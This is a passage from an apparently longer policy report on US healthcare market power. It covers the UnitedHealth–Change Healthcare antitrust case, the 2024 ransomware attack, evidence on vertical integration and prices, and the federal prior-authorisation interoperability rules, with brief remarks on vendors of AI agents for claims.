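The model also shows that forcing a leader to share its data would not always help customers. A newcomer that expects to get the data for free has less reason to cut its prices now to win customers and learn from them. Sharing harms customers mainly when the newcomer has a better basic product and is already offering large discounts, but can't quite win. Otherwise customers usually gain, because a stronger rival limits what the leader can charge. Hagiu and Wright add in *Data-enabled learning* that learning from data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects do, such as a phone network becoming more useful as more people join.

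A firm would gain market power more directly by controlling something its rivals need than by knowing the rules better than they do. An EHR vendor could make it expensive for other companies' agents to read charts, and an insurer that owned a clearinghouse could give rival insurers worse service or use their claims data against them. The US Justice Department made this argument about clearinghouses in 2022, when it sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare.

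## What the UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare merger showed

UnitedHealth Group agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion in January 2021. The group already owned the insurer UnitedHealthcare, as well as Optum, which sells software and services to UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Buying Change would let the group see claims on their way to UnitedHealthcare's rivals. The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to stop the purchase in February 2022 and lost after a two-week trial that August. The case is the closest a US court has come to deciding whether seeing rivals' claims gives a firm power over those rivals, although the evidence was mostly about claims rather than prior authorisation requests.

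### What Change owned

Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, showed slides at trial (*United States of America, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*) that put Change's share of commercial medical claims at 51%. Optum's review before the purchase estimated Change's share of medical claims at 50%.

The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022), explained how Change kept that position. About 800 companies that sell billing and records software included its service in their products, and Change paid many of them rebates for sending it claims. Its volume let it charge payers higher fees, which paid for larger rebates, which brought in more volume. This advantage came from Change's size and connections and did not depend on seeing what was in the claims.

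Change's standard contract also let it use claims for other purposes once it had removed patients' identities. It had such rights over about half of the claims it carried, or roughly a quarter of all commercial claims, but only 12% to 21% of the claims of UnitedHealthcare's main rivals. It licensed the data to drug companies and data firms, and did not sell it to insurers.

An insurer could not always prevent Change from obtaining rights to its claims, because the healthcare provider could grant them instead. Over 12 months, Change obtained rights to more than 13 million transactions involving one large national insurer that had granted it none. Anthem, another insurer, moved its direct connection from Change to a competitor by the end of 2019, but Change still carried some of Anthem's claims in 2020 because other companies routed them through it.

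Change also sold ClaimsXten, software that applies a payer's edits to every claim as it arrives. Nine of the ten largest insurers used it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Pretrial Brief* (2022). ClaimsXten had nearly 70% of the market and kept 99% of its customers. Optum sold its main competitor, which had about a quarter of the market.

Another Change product, InterQual, is more important to prior authorisation. Many hospitals and payers use its clinical criteria to decide whether care is medically necessary. Its main competitor is MCG, which the media company Hearst owns. UnitedHealth and Change promised to combine clinical criteria with patients' records so that doctors could use both during a visit. Before the lawsuit, the American Antitrust Institute told the Justice Department in a letter that it doubted this would cut costs soon (*Antitrust Review of UnitedHealth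 Group's Proposed Acquisition of Change Healthcare*, 2021). The department based none of its trial arguments on InterQual, so the court never decided whether an insurer should own criteria that its rivals use.

### The government's three arguments

The government mainly argued that UnitedHealth would use rivals' data against them. Paid claims reveal an insurer's discounts, contract terms and edits, so an analyst with enough of them could work out much of how a rival controls its costs. Suppose Cigna finds a new way to spot unnecessary blood tests. UnitedHealthcare could notice the pattern of refusals and copy the method. Cigna would then gain less from the idea and might invest less in the next one, and employers would eventually pay more for worse plans. The government said rivals would invest less even if UnitedHealthcare copied nothing, as long as they expected it to.

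Testimony and documents gave this argument some support. David Wichmann, UnitedHealth's chief executive when it agreed to the deal, had testified before the trial that Change's data rights were the foundation of the business case. A colleague's notes recorded his view of the purchase without those rights: "if it's just a commodity exchange, not as interested." A presentation on the deal by the consultancy McKinsey included the question "What's in it for UHC?", meaning UnitedHealthcare.

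The government also suggested that the data could improve Group Risk Analytics, an Optum tool that predicts an employer's medical costs. UnitedHealthcare used the tool when bidding for employers with 51 to 300 eligible staff. With better predictions, the insurer could avoid companies whose workers were likely to be ill.

The government's second argument was that the merger would let UnitedHealth raise its rivals' costs. Optum and Change were each developing a platform that would apply an insurer's edits before the provider submitted a claim. The government said that after the merger UnitedHealth would control the only such platform with enough connections, and could delay selling it to other insurers or refuse to sell it.

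Gowrisankaran tested whether withholding the platform would be profitable for UnitedHealth. The company would lose the profit from selling it but gain profit from members who left rival insurers for UnitedHealthcare. The court redacted the real forecast of lost profit, so the numbers in this example are invented. If UnitedHealth gave up $50 million in sales profit and gained an average of $100 for every member its rivals lost, it would come out ahead once rivals lost more than 500,000 members. Gowrisankaran concluded that the actual gain would probably cover the loss.

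Finally, the government argued that UnitedHealth would own both leading claims-editing products, with 94% of the market by the government's count, and that customers would lose the discounts of up to 30% that the two sellers had offered to win business from each other.

### UnitedHealth's answers

UnitedHealth's first answer was that its rules, known as firewalls, barred it from sharing one customer's sensitive information with a part of the group that competes with that customer. One such policy had been in place since 2007, and UnitedHealth added a stricter one for this deal in May 2022. The companies' *Post-Trial Brief of Defendants UnitedHealth Group Incorporated and Change Healthcare Inc* (2022) argued that the government had searched for a breach for 18 months and found none.

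In January 2021, an Optum employee told UnitedHealth Group's chief privacy officer that the firewalls might let a few UnitedHealthcare users see other insurers' drug claims. According to Gowrisankaran's slides, some people with UnitedHealthcare email addresses still had permission a year later. The court found no evidence that anyone had used such access.

UnitedHealth also said that misusing rivals' data would put too much revenue at risk. Customers outside the group paid Optum about $63 billion in 2021, and executives said that any insurer that caught one part of Optum misusing its data would stop trusting all of it. Optum already held claims, contracts and payment rules from many rivals, and had contracts with about 220 of the country's 230 payers. The companies argued that Optum could already have spied on its rivals if it had wanted to.

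The government replied that holding data is different from having the right to reuse it. Optum had tried since at least 2016 to get reuse rights from its insurance customers, but they struck out the clause each time. Optum's past behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do with Change's much broader rights.

The two sides also disagreed about whether customers could leave. Gowrisankaran found that only 2.8% of Change's provider customers stopped using its clearinghouse between 2018 and 2019, and 4.6% the following year. Those who left accounted for 0.4% of claims each year. UnitedHealth pointed out that 30.2% of provider customers had cut the claims they sent through Change by at least half between 2018 and 2020. Both figures can be true because a customer can move much of its business without leaving. But some of the 30.2% may have been practices that shrank or closed, and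 the percentage counts a small office the same as a hospital.

Erlanger Health, a hospital system, estimated that switching would take 10 to 12 months, involve at least 100 employees and cost more than $1 million. It paid Change $660,000 a year for clearinghouse services and would also have had to replace the billing software it bought in the same package. If Erlanger spread a $1 million switching cost over three years, Change could have raised its annual price by about half before switching became worthwhile. But Erlanger's position may have been unusual, and a competitor might have paid some of the switching cost to win the contract.

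### How the court decided

Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for UnitedHealth on September 19, 2022. US law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the government has to show that such harm is likely. A high combined market share creates a presumption of harm when two direct competitors merge, but not when a company buys a supplier to its rivals. The government therefore needed specific evidence for its arguments about data and costs.

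The government did have that advantage for claims editing. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The merger would have raised that measure by 3,577 points to 8,831. But UnitedHealth had already agreed to sell ClaimsXten to TPG, a private equity firm, for $2.2 billion. Nichols examined whether TPG was experienced and independent, whether the price was adequate, and whether the sale included everything the business needed. About 375 employees, including the managers, would move with the software, and TPG planned to raise annual research spending from $14 million to $30 million by 2026. He concluded that competition would be at least as strong as before and ordered the sale of the business, which is now called Lyric.

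The argument about data had four steps, and the government had to prove all of them:

| What the government had to prove | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|
| Optum would gain new data on rival insurers and rights to use it | Assumed to be true, though the government had not measured how much of the data would be new |
| Optum would have an incentive to share it with UnitedHealthcare | It had some incentive, but a stronger one to protect customers' data |
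| Rival insurers would innovate less as a result | No evidence from any rival supported this |
| Competition would fall substantially | The government made no attempt to show how much it would fall |

On the incentive to share data, Nichols gave most weight to executives' testimony, the firewalls, Optum's contracts and the revenue at risk. On innovation, he relied on employees of the rival insurers Cigna, Aetna and Anthem, who all said that the merger would not make their companies compete or innovate less. A former Cigna employee said Cigna would be more careful about where it put its claims edits, but she was talking about ClaimsXten, which UnitedHealth was selling.

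The judge rejected the argument about raising rivals' costs partly because neither platform existed yet. Optum had never withheld a product from other insurers, and he did not object to its practice of testing new products with UnitedHealthcare first. He also preferred the executives' account of their strategy to Gowrisankaran's calculation. Gowrisankaran had weakened the government's case by wrongly testifying before the trial that Optum kept two products for UnitedHealthcare alone.

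### What the ruling left open

Nichols decided that the government had not proved harm was likely, but he did not find that the merger was harmless. He accepted that claims data could be valuable to a competitor, and that the purchase could let UnitedHealth do some things it could not do before. The government also had to prove four steps. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of harm would be only 24%. The government would lose, as the law intends, but that chance could still worry a rival insurer.

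The revenue argument was also less conclusive than it seemed, because the $63 billion was revenue rather than profit, and Optum would lose it only if customers found out. If Optum earned a 5% profit on that revenue and had a one-in-20 chance of being caught, the expected loss would be about $160 million for each year that customers stayed away. If Optum lost only the outside customers of its data and software business, which brought in $4.1 billion in revenue at a 25% margin, the expected loss would be about $50 million. Lawsuits would add to these losses. UnitedHealth might still have more to lose than to gain, but nobody at trial calculated either amount.

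Optum's chance of being caught was therefore crucial. Gowrisankaran said rivals would never know. UnitedHealth replied that working out a rival's methods would take a team of analysts months, which would be hard to hide. The American Antitrust Institute had warned that rivals would find it very hard to detect algorithms favouring UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth's argument is more convincing for a deliberate project than for a model that has learned from everyone's claims and recommends slightly better edits to its owner.

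The rivals' testimony is good evidence that the merger did not alarm them, but employees have little reason to tell a court that their company will stop trying to innovate. The government feared that insurers would not pay to develop some new ideas, which would also be hard for anyone to observe.

The Justice Department appealed the ruling in November 2022, after UnitedHealth had completed the purchase. It dropped the appeal in March 2023, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

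### The ransomware attack

On February 21, 2024, criminals locked Change's systems with ransomware, software that encrypts files until the victim pays. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details for a remote-access portal that did not require a second form of identification. UnitedHealth disconnected Change to contain the attack and paid a $22 million ransom.

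Doctors and hospitals that relied on Change could no longer use it to send claims, check patients' cover or receive payments, and many pharmacies could not process insured prescriptions. Pharmacy systems were mostly working again in early March, and UnitedHealth began reconnecting medical claims later that month, but it did not report the clearinghouse fully restored until November. The attackers took data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to UnitedHealth's 2025 report to federal regulators.

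In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported financial harm. In an AMA survey a few weeks later, 80% of respondents said their practices had lost revenue and 55% had used personal money to cover expenses. Practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer, and some of the missing revenue was late rather than lost, though a small practice can fail while waiting for money it is owed. UnitedHealth lent providers more than $9 billion to tide them over, so some practices were borrowing from the company that owned both the failed clearinghouse and an insurer they billed.

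How quickly a provider could switch depended on how it was connected. Many billing software companies connect to several clearinghouses, so they could send claims another way. A hospital like Erlanger, which bought its billing software from Change, faced a much longer project. Even a provider that switched could not send electronic claims to a payer that accepted them only through Change. Many providers had to use paper or insurers' websites in the meantime, and some eventually moved to competitors such as Stedi.

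Change's customers therefore depended on it heavily, as the government had argued in court, but they already did before UnitedHealth bought the company. The attack also doesn't show that Change could charge more than competitors, because a customer that needs months to leave in an emergency may still be able to switch when its contract ends. The trial had not settled this either, since Gowrisankaran gave no opinion on whether Optum would raise the price of the existing clearinghouse.

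The merger may have made the attack worse, but the evidence so far comes from a lawsuit. A Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund are suing UnitedHealth's directors and executives on behalf of the company. They allege that the company ignored security weaknesses that led to the attack (Hughes 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). They also allege that it rushed to integrate Change so that nobody could undo the deal (Potter 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). If that is true, a court would now find it harder to order UnitedHealth to sell Change.

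### UnitedHealth's conduct since the merger

Optum now sells Optum Real, a claim-checking service much like the platforms that were only ideas at trial. UnitedHealthcare was the first insurer to use it, which fits the pattern Nichols accepted, in which Optum tests a product with its sister company and then sells it to everyone. The government's argument would be stronger if rival insurers had to wait much longer than a normal test takes, or got a worse version.

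Regulators have looked at other parts of the group. In June 2026, UnitedHealth reached a proposed settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which accuses the largest pharmacy benefit managers, including Optum Rx, of inflating the cost of insulin. CVS Health had done the same some months earlier (Olsen, 2026, *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*). In October, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, was investigating whether UnitedHealth's refusals of care broke the state's consumer protection law (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). One study found that prices rose at surgery centres after Optum bought them, according to Healthcare Dive's *Payer/provider relationships*.

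In July 2025, UnitedHealth confirmed a Justice Department investigation of its Medicare business. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in February 2024 that the department was also conducting an antitrust investigation of the group, but no public case over Change appears to have followed.

None of these matters is about whether UnitedHealthcare has used rivals' claims data, and no public evidence seems to have emerged that it has. Other insurers are better placed than outsiders to find out, because Optum's contracts typically let them audit how it protects their data.

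## What happens to prices when one firm owns several stages

Outsiders can't easily tell whether UnitedHealth uses rivals' claims data against them, but they can compare prices. UnitedHealth, CVS Health and Cigna each own a large insurer, a pharmacy benefit manager and pharmacies. UnitedHealth's Optum also runs clinics and surgery centres that treat other insurers' members. Researchers have studied these businesses to test whether common ownership raises or lowers prices.

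### Why common ownership could lower or raise prices

Two firms that each add a mark-up can charge more than one firm would. Suppose a region has only one pharmacy benefit manager and one insurer. Drug cover costs the manager $20 per member per month. At a premium of $99, 1,000 people would buy cover, and each $1 cut attracts another 1,000. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the manager charges the insurer $60, the insurer charges members $80, and 20,000 people buy cover. If the two merge, their most profitable premium is $60, and 40,000 people buy. Their combined profit rises from $1.2 million a month to $1.6 million, so both the company and its members gain. The gain is smaller if competition has already reduced the mark-ups.

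Common ownership can also make it easier to coordinate care. *Market landscape and insurer–provider integration* cites Kaiser and Geisinger, which have long run insurance and care together. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient has more reason to prevent illness than one that charges for every visit. But common ownership doesn't guarantee these benefits. Patrick Conway, Optum's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that its clinic business had strayed from this model and built an oversized network.

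The main danger is foreclosure, in which an integrated firm charges rivals more for something they need, gives them worse service or refuses to supply them. The firm loses some sales but gains customers who leave the weakened rivals. This works best when the rivals have no other good supplier.

An insurer may also want to overpay clinics that its parent company owns because of the medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer spends on care and quality improvement. Federal law sets a minimum of 80% for individual and small-group plans and 85% for large groups, and insurers must refund any shortfall. An insurer that collects $1,000 from a large group and spends $800 on care owes a refund of $50. If it pays the clinics $50 more for the same care, it owes no refund, and the parent company keeps the $50.

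The rule does not apply to self-funded employer plans, where the employer would directly pay the extra cost if the insurer overpaid its sister clinics.

Large sums move within these companies. Optum took in $253 billion in 2024, about 60% of it from UnitedHealthcare, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers*. Carelon, the health services business of the insurer Elevance, got 75% of its $28.3 billion in revenue from sister companies. Becker's ASC Review's *5 insurers, $1.3 trillion, and the ASCs they own* describes an analysis for the Brookings Institution in which researchers warned that such payments create opportunities to hide profits and shut out rivals. The totals show how large those opportunities are, but not whether any particular price is too high.

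### What UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's doctors

Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, tested for overpayment using the prices that federal rules require insurers to publish. They compared UnitedHealthcare with Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield plans across 385,434 prices for 14 procedures at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas.

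Comparing payments to Optum's practices directly with payments to others could mislead, because Optum might own better or more expensive practices. Arnold and Fulton therefore also looked at what rival insurers paid. UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than its rivals did, and other practices 38% more. Its relative payments to Optum practices were thus 17% higher (1.62 / 1.38 = 1.17). Where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market, the difference was 61%.

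The 17% that Arnold and Fulton measured is not quite the gap between what UnitedHealthcare pays Optum and what it pays other doctors nearby, though some reports describe it that way. STAT, a health news outlet, made that simpler comparison in 2024 and found that UnitedHealthcare paid 13 of 16 Optum practices more than other practices in the same area.

UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it pays Optum in line with other providers. Its best objection is that the sample was small. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum made up less than 0.2% of the prices in the study, which is at most about 770 prices, or roughly two for each procedure in each metropolitan area. The 61% figure must be based on even fewer. The study also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the gap appeared after Optum bought the practices.

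UnitedHealth also argued, less convincingly, that it could not offer competitive plans if it paid Optum 17% more. If Optum's doctors received 5% of a plan's spending, paying them 17% more would raise the plan's costs by less than 1%, and the parent company would get much of that back. UnitedHealth complained that the study's funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, are biased, but that would not change the prices, which are public.

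The findings do not prove that UnitedHealth is evading the rule on care spending. Daniel Arnold, the lead author, told the Brown University School of Public Health that UnitedHealthcare may be gaming the system, but he did not accuse it of breaking the law. Overpaying would work best at practices that Optum owns, because an independent affiliate might keep the extra money. Optum oversees more than 90,000 doctors, but *The changing landscape of primary care* cites the company's 2024 testimony that it employed just under 10,000 of them.

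The researchers also worried that independent practices might struggle to compete with better-paid Optum clinics. UnitedHealthcare already paid independent practices more than its rivals did, averaging $139 for a moderately complex office visit, compared with $116 from Cigna and $86 from Aetna. But an independent practice could still lose doctors to an Optum clinic that is paid even more.

### What Optum charges other insurers

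The prices Optum charges rival insurers matter more to them than what its sister company, UnitedHealthcare, pays it. Derek Lake and colleagues compared 24 surgery centres that Optum acquired with a control group, before and after the purchase. Their main data were claims from 2015 to 2018, excluding UnitedHealthcare's.

After Optum bought SCA, a large chain of surgery centres, in early 2017, prices to rival insurers rose by 11%, or $239 per procedure, across seven common services, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum's provider acquisitions tied to price increases for rival insurers*. The rise began about six months after the purchase and lasted to the end of the study period. It was largest where the centres already had a high market share or where Optum also owned many doctors' practices nearby. In the most integrated markets, it exceeded $370 per procedure.

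Most of the increase came from the fees of doctors employed by Optum, which fits Lake and colleagues' explanation that Optum could negotiate for doctors and surgery centres together. An insurer that wanted Optum's doctors in its network would find it hard to refuse the centres' prices. But a hospital group or private equity firm that owned the same doctors and centres might have gained the same bargaining power, so the study does not show that an insurer's ownership made the difference.

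SCA Health, as the chain is now called, objected that the data were narrow and covered few markets. That is a fair criticism of the estimate that the increases could cost $67 million a year across all services, because it extrapolates from seven procedures costing $10.1 million. The criticism is weaker for the 11% figure, which comes from following the same centres over time.

Optum's purchases of doctors' practices had less effect on prices. *The Impact of Health Insurer Acquisitions of Physician Practices* used rival insurers' claims to follow 12 practices that Optum bought between 2015 and 2019. On average, their prices did not change significantly compared with those at similar practices. Prices at the largest practice rose by 4.5%, but prices at the acquired practices had already been rising faster than elsewhere.

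A September 2026 study of surgery centres complicates the picture further. Researchers from Brown, Columbia, Cornell and RAND compared the facility fees that insurers had negotiated in 2023, which exclude the doctors' own fees. Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* gives these averages:

| Procedure and centre | UnitedHealthcare paid | Rival insurers paid |
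|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy, centres UnitedHealth owns | $4,401 | $5,840 |
| Arthroscopy, other centres | $5,463 | $7,149 |
| Colonoscopy, centres UnitedHealth owns | $1,690 | $3,315 |
| Colonoscopy, other centres | $2,618 | $3,502 |

Arnold and Fulton's method gives the opposite result here. On these averages, UnitedHealthcare's relative payments to its own centres were about 1% lower for arthroscopy and 32% lower for colonoscopy. This is hard to reconcile with a general policy of overpaying sister companies, and it fits the theory that common ownership removes a mark-up. Any benefit to patients depends on whether UnitedHealthcare passes the savings on in lower premiums, which the study did not measure.

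Rival insurers paid less for arthroscopy at UnitedHealth's centres than at others, and about the same for colonoscopy. This is compatible with the 11% price rise that Lake and colleagues found, because a centre with low prices could still be cheaper than its competitors after the rise. They also found that the rise was mainly in doctors' fees, which the September study left out. Rival insurers paid nearly twice as much as UnitedHealthcare for a colonoscopy at UnitedHealth's centres, which could help UnitedHealthcare win members from them over time.

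### Pharmacy benefit managers and rival insurers

Three pharmacy benefit managers, CVS Caremark, Cigna's Express Scripts and UnitedHealth's Optum Rx, handle about 80% of US prescription claims. Insurers without their own manager often have to hire one that belongs to a competitor. That manager could keep more of the rebates it negotiates, charge higher fees or favour drugs that cost the client more. The client may not notice because the contracts are opaque.

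Gray, Alpert and Sood (2025), in *Disadvantaging Rivals*, studied what happened after UnitedHealth bought Catamaran in July 2015. Catamaran was the last large independent pharmacy benefit manager serving Medicare's separate drug plans. They linked records of which manager each plan used to premiums from 2010 to 2018, then compared insurers that had to buy pharmacy benefit services from a competitor with insurers that had their own manager.

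The two groups' premiums had followed similar trends until 2014. After the merger, premiums at the insurers without a manager rose by $22 a month relative to the others, about 42% of the average premium of $53. The percentage is large partly because the federal subsidy is fixed, so members pay all of any increase in a plan's price. UnitedHealth's own premiums did not fall relative to those of other integrated insurers. It already had a manager before the merger, so it had little double mark-up left to remove.

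Insurers that had used Catamaran raised premiums by about $15, while those already using a competing pharmacy benefit manager raised them by $31. The second group could still use their existing managers but could no longer threaten to move to a large independent one. The ten insurers in that group that kept the same manager raised premiums by nearly $32, while the five that switched raised them by about $18. This suggests that managers charge more to clients that don't shop around, although the sample is too small to be sure.

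Gray and colleagues could not see the contracts, so they inferred higher charges from higher premiums. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as changes in plan quality that their data did not capture.

Brot, Che and Handel (2025), in *Pharmacy Benefit Managers and Vertical Relationships in Drug Supply*, found a much smaller effect with a different method. They built a model of how drug companies, pharmacy benefit managers and insurers bargain, and fitted it to Medicare data on blood thinners. They used it to simulate separating CVS Caremark from SilverScript, the Medicare drug insurer that CVS owns. For every $100 in rebates, Caremark passed on $59 to First United American, a small rival of SilverScript. Without its link to SilverScript, it would have passed on $61.

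The effect was small because the rival could use another list of covered drugs at a reasonable cost. Gray and colleagues studied a market that had just lost its main independent supplier, and premiums would also reflect fees and services that the rebate model leaves out. In both papers, integration can raise rivals' costs by an amount that depends on the rivals' alternatives. The model also covers only one type of drug and one small insurer, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole market.

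### Pharmacies that belong to the managers

The managers also own pharmacies that dispense specialty drugs, a loose category of mostly expensive medicines for serious illnesses. A manager decides how much a plan pays a pharmacy for each drug, so it can set the price its own pharmacy receives. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined this using records the agency had ordered the companies to produce. In their first report, in July 2024, they found that pharmacies belonging to the three largest managers received 68% of the revenue from dispensing specialty drugs in 2023, up from 54% in 2016.

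The second report, the FTC's *Specialty Generic Drugs* (2025), compared what pharmacies received for 51 generic drugs with an estimate of what the drugs cost them. For patients in commercial plans between 2020 and 2022, the managers' own pharmacies received more than 11 times the estimated cost for 10 of the 46 drugs with data, while other pharmacies received that much for only four. The managers' pharmacies filled 44% of all commercial prescriptions for these drugs, but 72% of those with a mark-up above $1,000, which suggests that the managers may steer profitable prescriptions to their own pharmacies.

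Between 2017 and 2022, the managers' pharmacies took in $7.3 billion more than the drugs' estimated cost. Some of this paid for staff and delivery. But the cost estimate comes mainly from small pharmacies, which usually pay more for drugs than large ones, so the true mark-ups were probably higher. In Medicare plans, the number of drugs with very high mark-ups was similar at the managers' pharmacies and at others, so common ownership can't explain all of the high prices. The report did not consider whether any company had broken the law.

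The FTC has since settled its insulin lawsuit with Express Scripts and CVS Caremark. It had accused them and Optum Rx of favouring insulin with high list prices because they earned larger rebates and fees on it. The settlements stop the managers' standard contracts from tying their fees to list prices, and let employers base patients' payments on the price after rebates. The FTC estimates that the Caremark settlement will save consumers up to $8.5 billion over ten years. In October 2026, Democrats in Congress criticised the settlements for imposing no fines and letting the companies keep past profits, according to NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026). NCPA represents independent pharmacists, who compete with the managers' pharmacies. The FTC was still considering Optum Rx's proposed settlement in July.

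Congress also changed the rules in February 2026. From 2028, managers in Medicare's drug programme may earn only flat fees for services they perform. Employers will receive reports twice a year showing, among other things, whether their plan's design steers patients to the manager's own pharmacies (Pharmacy Times' *PBM Reform Within 2026 Appropriations Bill Signed Into Law* (2026)). The law also requires managers to pass on rebates, but PCMA, their trade group, says they already give employers nearly all of them (PCMA's *Inside PBM Reform*). If so, that requirement will cost them little, and their pharmacy income will matter more.

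### What carries over to AI agents

These studies cover ownership of clinics, pharmacies, benefit managers and insurers. None measured what a firm gains from seeing data across several stages, or from owning the software that handles requests. The sizes of the price effects don't carry over to AI agents, because an insurer needs surgeons near its members, whereas a hospital can buy an agent from a company anywhere in the country. Overpaying a sister software company would also do little to help an insurer meet the rule on care spending, because processing claims mostly counts as administration.

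The lesson about alternatives applies better here. Premiums rose when insurers lost the option of using the last large independent benefit manager, including at insurers that had never used it. By that logic, the supply of clinical criteria is more worrying than the supply of agents. UnitedHealth acquired InterQual when it bought Change, so if another insurer bought InterQual's main competitor, MCG, hospitals and payers would have no large independent supplier of criteria left. Providers that need a clearinghouse or an agent can still choose from several independent companies, including new ones such as Stedi.

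There is evidence that insurers paid more when they did not switch, and the same could be true of hospitals buying software. A hospital that never compares vendors is easier to overcharge, whether or not its vendor has better data. Hospitals can protect themselves by asking for competing bids before a contract ends.

The closest case to foreclosure of a software company involves pharmacy "hubs", digital platforms that help patients get and pay for drugs and can manage prior authorisation for them. In January 2026, House Judiciary Committee staff published a report on how CVS protects itself from these competitors. The FTC was concerned that Caremark interfered with pharmacies that worked with hubs. According to the FTC, the Caremark settlement bars such unfair interference and appoints a monitor to receive complaints. Caremark could have held back the hubs without better data, because it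 controlled the pharmacy network their partners depended on. An insurer could put similar pressure on an independent AI vendor by limiting its access to a portal or a structured interface.

None of these studies covers concentration or prices among the companies that sell AI agents for claims and prior authorisation. Vendors' published figures can't be turned into market shares because they use different units. For example, Tennr counts documents and Stedi counts transactions. A useful measure would count the requests each vendor handles for each type of provider and payer, and track what customers pay per request.

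If R1 completes its purchase of Humata Health, the deal could provide a first test. Researchers could compare how prices change after the sale for Humata's customers and for customers of vendors that stayed independent. They would also need to check whether hospitals that use another company's billing software get slower service or worse terms than R1's own clients.

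## Whether common standards and published rules remove the advantage

A new firm would have less catching up to do if every insurer answered electronic questions about its rules in the same format. A federal rule will require many insurers to do this from January 1, 2027, and the industry has promised to go further. Common formats should make connecting to insurers cheaper for everyone, but a firm could still have an advantage if it knows how insurers behave in practice or controls access to patients' charts.

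### What the federal rule requires

CMS issued the rule, CMS-0057-F, in January 2024. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (CMS, 2024). Since January 2026, all of these except the marketplace plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. An insurer can sometimes extend the seven days to 14, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. The limits probably affect only the slowest cases, since Medicare Advantage insurers already answered most requests sooner.

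Insurers must also give a specific reason for every refusal and publish statistics each year. In the first set, insurers' refusal rates in 2025 ranged from 2% to 25% (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*).

By January 2027, the insurers must have four application programming interfaces (APIs). One gives patients their own records, including prior authorisations. Another gives doctors in the insurer's network their patients' claims, clinical data and authorisations. A third lets a patient's new insurer collect up to five years of data from the old one, if the patient agrees. The fourth handles prior authorisation requests. The interfaces for doctors and other insurers leave out what the insurer paid, so they don't show anyone the whole process.

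### One request, from order to decision

The patient with the injured hand had a Medicare Advantage plan, so the rule would cover a similar MRI request next year. An industry project called Da Vinci has written a technical guide for each of three steps.

When the doctor orders the scan, the EHR sends the insurer a query identifying the patient and the procedure, and the insurer's system indicates whether the scan needs approval. This step is called Coverage Requirements Discovery. If the scan doesn't need approval, the office can book it.

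If the scan needs approval, the insurer sends an electronic form listing the facts and documents it wants. The form can include instructions for finding each answer in the chart. The software might fill in the diagnosis and the date of the fall, and leave the doctor to describe how weak the hand is. A language model could help with facts that appear only in free-text notes. Epic has described AI tools that help providers fill in these forms inside its software.

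The EHR then sends the request with the completed form. The insurer approves the request until a stated date, refuses it with a reason, or asks for more information. In Epic's design, the software can start this step without anyone pressing a button.

Under the new system, the doctor could have learned while placing the order that the plan required an X-ray first, and could then have either sent the patient for one or challenged the requirement immediately. But the plan could still have applied a stricter criterion than Medicare's.

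The 2024 rule requires a common data format, FHIR, but only recommends the three guides. Two insurers could therefore both comply and still have interfaces that work differently.

### Employer plans and drugs

The rule doesn't apply to employer plans. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed to reform prior authorisation in their self-funded plans (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). Other employers don't have to do the same.

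The 2024 rule also leaves out drugs. In April 2026 CMS proposed another rule, CMS-0062-P, to cover many of them. It distinguishes drugs that a plan covers as medical care, such as an infusion in a clinic, from those it covers through a pharmacy. CMS (2026) describes how the proposal would affect each kind of request:

| Request | Under the 2024 rule | Under the April 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
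| Scan or operation, in a plan the 2024 rule covers | Common interface from January 2027 | Insurers must follow the technical guides from October 2027 |
| Drug covered as medical care, in the same plans | Not covered | Common interface from October 2027 |
| Pharmacy drug, Medicaid, CHIP or marketplace plan | Not covered | Electronic pharmacy standards from October 2027, as Medicare drug plans already have |
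| Scan or operation, employer plan | Not covered | Common format for plans that exchange requests electronically, two to three years after a final rule takes effect |
| Pharmacy drug, employer plan | Not covered | Apparently no change |

The woman seeking etanercept would gain nothing from the 2024 rule. If she has an employer plan, she would probably gain nothing from the proposal either, because patients usually get the drug from a pharmacy.

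Public comment on the proposal closed on June 15. In August, CMS's annual hospital payment rule adopted newer versions of the technical guides, effective October 1, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* from WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data. The drug requirements still appear to be only a proposal.

### How much of this works today

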